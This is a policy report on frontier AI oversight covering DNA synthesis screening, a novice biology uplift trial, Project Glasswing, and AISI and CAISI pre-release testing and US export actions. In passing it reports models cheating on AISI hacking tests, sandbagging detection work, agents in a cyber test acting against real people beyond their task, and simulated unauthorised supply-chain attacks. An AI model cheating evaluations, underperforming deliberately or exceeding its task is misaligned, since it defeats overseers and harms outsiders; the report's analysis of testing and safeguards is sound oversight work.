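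The emphasis on DNA makes sense because a protein design is only information until somebody makes the protein. Most laboratories do this by ordering DNA that carries the instructions for it. The scientist sends the sequence to a supplier, whose software compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA. Otherwise, a specialist examines what the sequence does, since many matches are harmless, and the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the work is legitimate. The supplier then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and may alert the authorities.

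No independent body checks whether the scientists keep their commitments. The main suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with a common screening protocol, and they largely vouch for their own compliance. In 2024 the Biden administration tried to spread screening by requiring federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that declared they were doing it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

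At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a general law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission had proposed one for the EU in December 2025. Without a legal duty, suppliers that screen must pay for it, and competitors that don't can charge less. Careful AI companies face the same problem. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, without placing an order that a supplier could screen.

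AI has added a technical gap because screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, and a protein designed by AI may work like a toxin without closely resembling it. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that such designs could pass the screening tools then in use. Before publishing, the team told the suppliers and software makers and worked with them on a fix. The improved tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A non-profit now controls access to the study's sensitive details. This is about as good as cooperation gets in this area, but it depended on Microsoft choosing to look for the flaw and report it.

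### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A different worry is that general-purpose chatbots could teach laboratory skills to people who have none. Companies usually test for this with written questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested it in a laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked, while the other could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology answers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the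 tasks unconnected, so nobody made anything dangerous. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

On the main measure, completing all three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. More people succeeded at growing cells with AI (69%) than without it (55%), but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

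AI may still have helped despite these results. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps on most measures. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore likely for novices using those models, and a very large one is unlikely.

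The trial's timing matters most for policy now. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5.5, and people have had another year of practice in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Luca Righetti, who produced the GovAI estimate of epidemic deaths, was one of the trial's two senior authors. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 were not giving novices the skills that his estimate assumes graduates would gain, but it can't show how much current models help people with scientific training.

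The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, funded the trial with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design and operations. A finding of little danger suits those companies, so their involvement deserves some suspicion. However, the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and they report the results that favour AI alongside those that do not. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The larger problem is that the paper appeared six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already available. Governments would need trials like this one every year to keep up.

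### Project Glasswing

AI can be used for both good and harm in software security, as it can in biology. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic chose not to release it to the public and instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations Anthropic selected so that they could repair their software before others built similar models.

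Anthropic's announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

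The model's early results support the case for restricting it. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Had Anthropic released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have found many of the same flaws before they were fixed. Outsiders agreed, including the independent software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

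Flaws remain a risk until someone fixes them, and Anthropic soon found that checking, reporting and fixing them was slower than finding them. The model can write fixes, but maintainers still have to review them. The original split of resources therefore looks wrong, because Anthropic's cash donations came to only 4% of the value of its credits, and credits help most with finding flaws, which had already become easy.

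The main objection is that Anthropic chose the participants itself and left out the people who judge risk on the public's behalf. Tech Policy Press published a complaint that Anthropic had turned to the world's most powerful companies, which profit from AI, and brought in no civil society group or labour union, even though hundreds of organisations work on AI safety and accountability.

A union cannot repair an operating system, and giving a dangerous model to more organisations makes a leak more likely. That is a good reason to limit who uses the model, but a much weaker one for leaving the same groups out of decisions about whose software comes first. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. Hospital staff and patients' groups might have pointed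 this out in April if they had been involved in those decisions.

In June, Anthropic followed a clearer principle, choosing organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic had consulted its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but listed no unions or public-interest groups. Choosing organisations this way also tends to favour large suppliers over, say, a regional hospital network. That is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, but it still puts some people's safety ahead of others'.

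*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* calls Glasswing the most robust attempt so far at self-governance for frontier models, but notes that Anthropic drives it and that it leaves out some other developers. Anthropic acted before the US government began limiting releases itself, so the alternative in April was probably a public launch or complete secrecy, and Glasswing was better than either. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public- and private-sector members might eventually be the best home for such work. In October 2026 it instead moved Glasswing's members into an expanded version of its own access programme, in which security teams apply to Anthropic.

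## How government institutes test models before release

Anthropic itself judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. Such a judgement is easier to trust when someone outside the company has also tested the model, as AISI did. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models for their governments, often before the public can use them. By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

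### From the agreement to the published result

A test starts with an agreement between the developer and the institute, usually a voluntary memorandum. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it alone shows how well the model refuses but not what it could do if somebody got past the refusals. Developers therefore often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, but they can decline to do so, and they control when testers get access. The version tested may not be final. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its launch and later received a newer version of the model, which its first results did not cover.

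The institute chooses which risks to test for, but a developer can narrow that choice by withholding the model version or technical details that a test needs.

In the simplest tests, a model answers hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. In harder ones, the model gets software tools and a long task, such as attacking a simulated company network. In red-teaming, specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards. The results depend heavily on the set-up. AISI has found that letting a model use more computing power changes how capable it appears, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It has also compared ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. These problems show why *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure AI safety.

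AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. AISI was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. It deserves credit for disclosing the incident, which shows that a government test can put outsiders at risk.

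After the test, the institute privately gives its findings to the developer, which can fix the problems, dispute them or do nothing. A voluntary memorandum gives the institute no power to delay a release, although the US government showed in 2026 that it could restrict models by other means.

Institutes publish their results last, if they publish them at all. AISI publishes many of its results but leaves out some details. NIST's public announcements of the American agreements contain no promise to publish findings and no information about whether a company can block publication.

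### The American agreements

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST also planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1.

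On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In 2024 the institute's stated aim was to advance "safe and trustworthy AI innovation" across a range of risks. The 2026 announcement focuses on national security, and one of its aims is for the government to understand how the United States is doing in international AI competition.

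The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This is an advantage over private testers, because officials who study weapons and foreign hackers know things they can't tell a company or a university. But the commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, which may make it awkward for CAISI to report unfavorably on the companies it serves.

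CAISI is also close to politics. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was director for four days before reportedly being pushed out. Chris Fall replaced him. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Technical staff can keep working through such changes, and CAISI kept testing although many people had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI. But a company that wanted gentler treatment could still appeal to the centre's political superiors.

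In May CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. The announcement shows that testing is now routine and that companies do share models early. It doesn't show how many models CAISI tested, since one model may account for several evaluations, or how many of the tests took place before release. It also doesn't show how long the testers had, what they found or whether any company changed or delayed a product as a result. An "unreleased" model might be one that a company held back as too dangerous or one that it planned to launch the following week. CAISI could publish most of this information in a yearly table without helping attackers.

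### What the tests cover

Both institutes concentrate on harms that could be sudden and severe. AISI's main subjects include hacking and the help a model could give someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. It also examines whether models act against their users' intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research. CAISI's agreements refer generally to "national security-related capabilities and risks."

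Discrimination is the clearest omission. A model could do well on every cyber and biology test and still reject job applicants unfairly. AISI's research outside its pre-release tests includes studies of political persuasion, fraud, flattery by chatbots and the effects of AI on work, but no title in its list of posts from 2024 to 2026 mentions discrimination.

This division of labour is defensible because governments have secret knowledge about weapons that nobody else can bring to a test, whereas an academic can check a public model for bias by giving it pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But the academic can usually do this only after release, when employers may already be using the model, and somebody has to pay for the work. Customers may also take "tested by the government" to mean that a model is safe in general.

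### Strengthening safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI

The institutes also help companies improve their safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of this work with AISI and CAISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant both to inform governments about risk and to help developers make their systems more secure.

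The most useful access went well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. Anthropic let the testers examine successive versions of the filters that block dangerous answers. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models that would not refuse requests, and let it read the reasoning of the system that watches for misuse. Whittaker adds in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that testers found more complex weaknesses when they could see the filters' decisions as they happened and stay in contact with the company over a long period. A tester who sees only a refusal has to guess which safeguard caused it and how close the attempt came to succeeding.

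In response to testing, Anthropic corrected particular faults and changed the design of its filters. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

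These are mostly the companies' own accounts of successful collaborations, and companies have little reason to write about failed ones. The specific faults and repairs are still good evidence that the work was useful, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards are now strong, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the testers missed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that could still defeat the best-defended systems.

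### The Zero Energy test

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a government test can contribute to a release decision. AISI tested the models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. AISI had deliberately built a weak path into its earlier ranges for the model to find. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of these, which represented a small, poorly defended company.

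The new range, called Zero Energy, had no planted attack path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could find and use a way into a carefully secured company network without help. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

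AISI received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the public launch and spent four days testing it, starting on 10 November. It ran all the models with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
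| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

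The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders seems more serious, since many companies pay people to notice an intruder who spends 15 hours in their systems. The error makes the exact times and costs less reliable, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range, so the jump in ability between the models is probably real.

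*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private testing firm Irregular, had reached a milder conclusion about the older of the two Astra models. It found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, so both results may be correct. A company that wanted reassurance could have quoted only Irregular's result, which is a good reason to have more than one tester.

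### What the result means for a release decision

OpenAI says a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy relates mainly to the second condition. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold.

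OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical but launched it with safeguards about a week after AISI's test and about two weeks before AISI published the results. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September. The case for releasing either model therefore rests on the safeguards, which AISI had switched off for its test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use.

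In OpenAI's published tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got past this layer of protection, and a determined attacker can keep trying. OpenAI adds other layers, including monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. Before release, a government would want to know how often skilled attackers get past all the layers together. It would also want evidence that nobody can steal the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring.

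OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying users over the following days. Glasswing's partners had already found that repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, so a few days' head start is of little use to defenders. If AISI's result had been available before the launch, it would have supported giving defenders access to the model's strongest hacking abilities weeks or months before other users.

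A test can still be useful after the launch. The NCSC responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, which it could do without OpenAI's permission. The warning also applies beyond OpenAI's products. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this gap might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If it does hold, by mid-2027 companies could face attackers using a freely available model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, and those attackers could remove its safeguards.

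### Joint tests between countries

Few governments can afford an institute like AISI, and a company has little reason to give dozens of institutes early access to its models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings national institutes together to compare methods. Its founding members in 2024 included Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

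The network's joint exercises are mainly about learning how to test. In one exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, institutes worked on tests for AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. This is useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or time limits, and their governments would then judge the danger differently. The network published points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, then met in Seoul that summer to continue its work on best practice. It has no authority over companies and does not approve models.

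Tests of particular models have mostly come from smaller partnerships. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed. In July 2026 the two countries' institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. An institute can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, but it may have to wait until the model is public. AISI has also agreed to work more closely with Australia's institute and with the German government.

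The findings that would help other countries most are likely to be the hardest to share. CAISI's new agreements allow for classified testing, and a government that finds a serious weakness in an American model may not want to tell every member of a network. Smaller countries will probably get good methods from the network long before they get early warnings of such weaknesses.

### Can a tester who needs permission be strict?

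Testers know that a company that dislikes a report can give their institute less access next time. Critics of voluntary testing conclude that such an institute will choose its words carefully and avoid the most awkward questions. AISI has not asked for stronger powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute to standards that the whole industry develops.

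AISI's record is better than you would expect from the critics' argument. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026, and on the 28th AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI can't have welcomed that, yet six weeks later it gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure to cooperate after its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, so a company with a better reputation might find it easier to refuse access.

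Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that testers with legal powers find little without technical access. The safeguard work supports them, since testers did best when they had models that didn't refuse requests, live information from the filters and long contact with the company's engineers. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it could hardly make engineers volunteer their long-standing worries about a particular filter. A company that resented the inspection might supply only what the law listed.

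That is a good argument for keeping the collaboration, but legislators could still require a minimum of access before release, including a version without safeguards and enough time to test it. They could also give the institute the right to publish a summary. Companies would be free to offer more. Some would probably become more guarded and bring lawyers to more meetings, but the institute could publish bad results without losing all its access. A legal minimum would also apply to developers that have signed no agreement. By May 2026, CAISI had announced agreements with five companies, and Meta was not one of them. Under a voluntary system, a developer that expects to do badly in a test can decline to take part.

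## The dispute over secrecy and state control in United States testing

Testing of frontier models in the United States was still officially voluntary in 2026. But in June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third model, and CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its findings. Many critics accept that officials should see dangerous models early, but object that nobody outside the process can read its rules or challenge its decisions.

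### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. It also describes a review of new models that starts with a classified test of their hacking ability. If a model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

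Press reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump withdrew it in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American firms in their race with China, according to another Just Security article. Thirty days is still long compared with the four days AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, but it is short if testers find a problem that takes months to fix.

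The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. AI developers help design the framework, but the order gives universities and civil society organisations no such role.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists ways a voluntary scheme could fail. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could leave out risky models, or the review could end before testers find a problem. Federal systems holding confidential details of many models would also become a target for attackers.

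### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. Budd supported the NSA's new role but asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that CAISI's public reports help other researchers and steer businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

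The halt was partial at first, since CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had given CAISI that task. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

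Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. But a finding that a Chinese chatbot repeats Communist Party positions wouldn't help an attacker, so the danger of misuse can't fully explain the change. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes in a test, such as the setup error in Zero Energy.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

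On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

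The episode reportedly began when security researchers at Amazon found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies computing power it needs, but *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also describes Amazon as a competitor. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claim before the government acted on it.

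Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives two conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the flaw as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. The trick had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

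The letter used an "is informed" requirement, which under export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in private and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

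Export law probably does not extend this far. The law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which the department has classed as a service outside the export rules.

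The government's best reply is probably that a rival laboratory could copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. However, the rule on foreigners in the United States exempts compiled software, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of copying has therefore not been enough in the past to bring software under the rule. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond any power Congress had granted.

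Fable 5 returned after 18 days according to Rasser, or 19 according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

Executive Order 14409 did nothing to prevent the withdrawal. It states that nothing in its section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but that disclaimer leaves export law and all other federal powers unchanged. A developer can lawfully refuse to join the review, but it has to consider what else the government might do to it.

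In early 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

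Cooperation had not protected Anthropic either. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, it had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A department with only an advisory role in the new review still issued the export order, before the classified test was in use. A company deciding how much to show the government could reasonably conclude that early testing would not protect it from a later complaint by a rival.

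### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks later the government got a similar result from OpenAI simply by asking. On 26 June OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 after telling the government which partners would take part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In a statement quoted by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

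De Mooy reported that roughly 100 organisations had approved early access in early August, and found no published criteria for choosing them. A hospital that was excluded could not learn why, or what it would have to change to qualify.

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it on time, or nearly so, and declined to publish it. The order requires a classified process for testing hacking ability but does not require officials to keep the rest of the framework secret. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on it.

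### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models without a law establishing one. Officials set the standard for new models, decide who gets early access and approve the public launch. Conner warns that secret rules could let a president give one political party an advanced model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's product to help a competitor. The Center is a liberal think tank and a firm opponent of Trump, but others reached a similar view. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee did so within days of the GPT-5.6 preview, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing, because the government had acted arbitrarily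 and after the model was in use.

The description is almost literally true of Fable 5, because the Commerce Department demanded a licence. The GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence, because the delay lasted only two weeks and OpenAI agreed to a request, though the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the public does not know whether either needed approval. The claim is therefore well supported for June and July but unproven for the months since, partly because of the secrecy.

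The administration has a serious security argument, much the same as Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead in AI. An official with export powers can respond within days to a fault in a model's safeguards, which Congress can rarely do.

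Selection by the government may also be fairer than selection by a company. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Healthcare and utilities were poorly represented among Project Glasswing's first partners. The government could correct this, but publishing its selection criteria would make it easier to believe that it had.

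De Mooy accepts the need for early review and shows that it does not have to be secret. For decades, American export rules have stated publicly how strong an encryption product must be before they apply, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. Developers might try to stay just below a published threshold, but they could hardly do so without making their models less dangerous in the ways it covers.

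Large companies may be less keen on published rules than their complaints suggest. Just Security's analysis of the order argues that firms with good access to the White House can gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a law that applies equally to everyone. Firms without that access would struggle to become trusted partners. But Anthropic has called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process, and an OpenAI executive has said the company will press for mandatory evaluations. Such laws could also burden smaller competitors, so supporting them doesn't prove that either company is acting against its interests.

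### Who directs CAISI

CAISI has had little stable leadership during these changes. Collin Burns was director for only four days in April. The Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The department's statement neither confirms nor rules out that explanation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director of CAISI while keeping his NIST job.

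Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an October report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Budd had also written to both about the publication halt. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That is plausible, because the department had acted against Anthropic while other agencies were still designing the review.

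On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), describes critics' fears that CAISI might change or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

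Both sides have a point. A tester who finds something alarming needs to reach someone who can act on it, and the White House is the best place to find that person. But an informal reporting line leaves no clear record of who asked to change a finding, or when. The AP did not report that anyone had altered a result, but now that CAISI has stopped publishing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

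### Britain's access to American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and no longer objected to developers giving AISI early access. When *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried the news, neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to requests for comment. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, which fits the report.

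The dispute was short, but it exposed a weakness in agreements that depend on goodwill. AISI could have lost its access because a third party objected, even if both companies were willing to cooperate. The more common worry is that a company will cut off a tester whose findings it dislikes. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States on joint testing did not stop the White House from making its request.

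The United States would have lost something too. AISI has about eight times CAISI's annual budget, according to the AP's figures. It also still publishes detailed results, which American companies and hospitals can read as easily as British ones can.

Britain could pass a law requiring early access to any model sold there, but a company that received opposite instructions from London and Washington would probably obey Washington, where it has more to lose. A binding agreement between the two governments would be more useful. It could guarantee AISI a minimum period with each model, allow the United States to object only in writing and for stated security reasons, and give CAISI the same rights over British models. Washington might see little benefit, because nearly all the models the agreement would cover are American. Britain's best argument is that its testers do work that CAISI can't currently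 afford.

### Possible repairs

The government could make some improvements without waiting for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The paper proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

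This would bring experts from universities and non-profits into a process that officials and companies now run. But the centres rely on government contracts, often from the same agencies they would be checking. That would make it hard for them to resist political pressure, even though they would be well placed to correct technical mistakes.

The Federation's other proposal would do more to limit favouritism. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a journalist could ask why a political donor's firm had been accepted. Publishing the criteria would cost very little and reveal nothing about how the NSA tests models.

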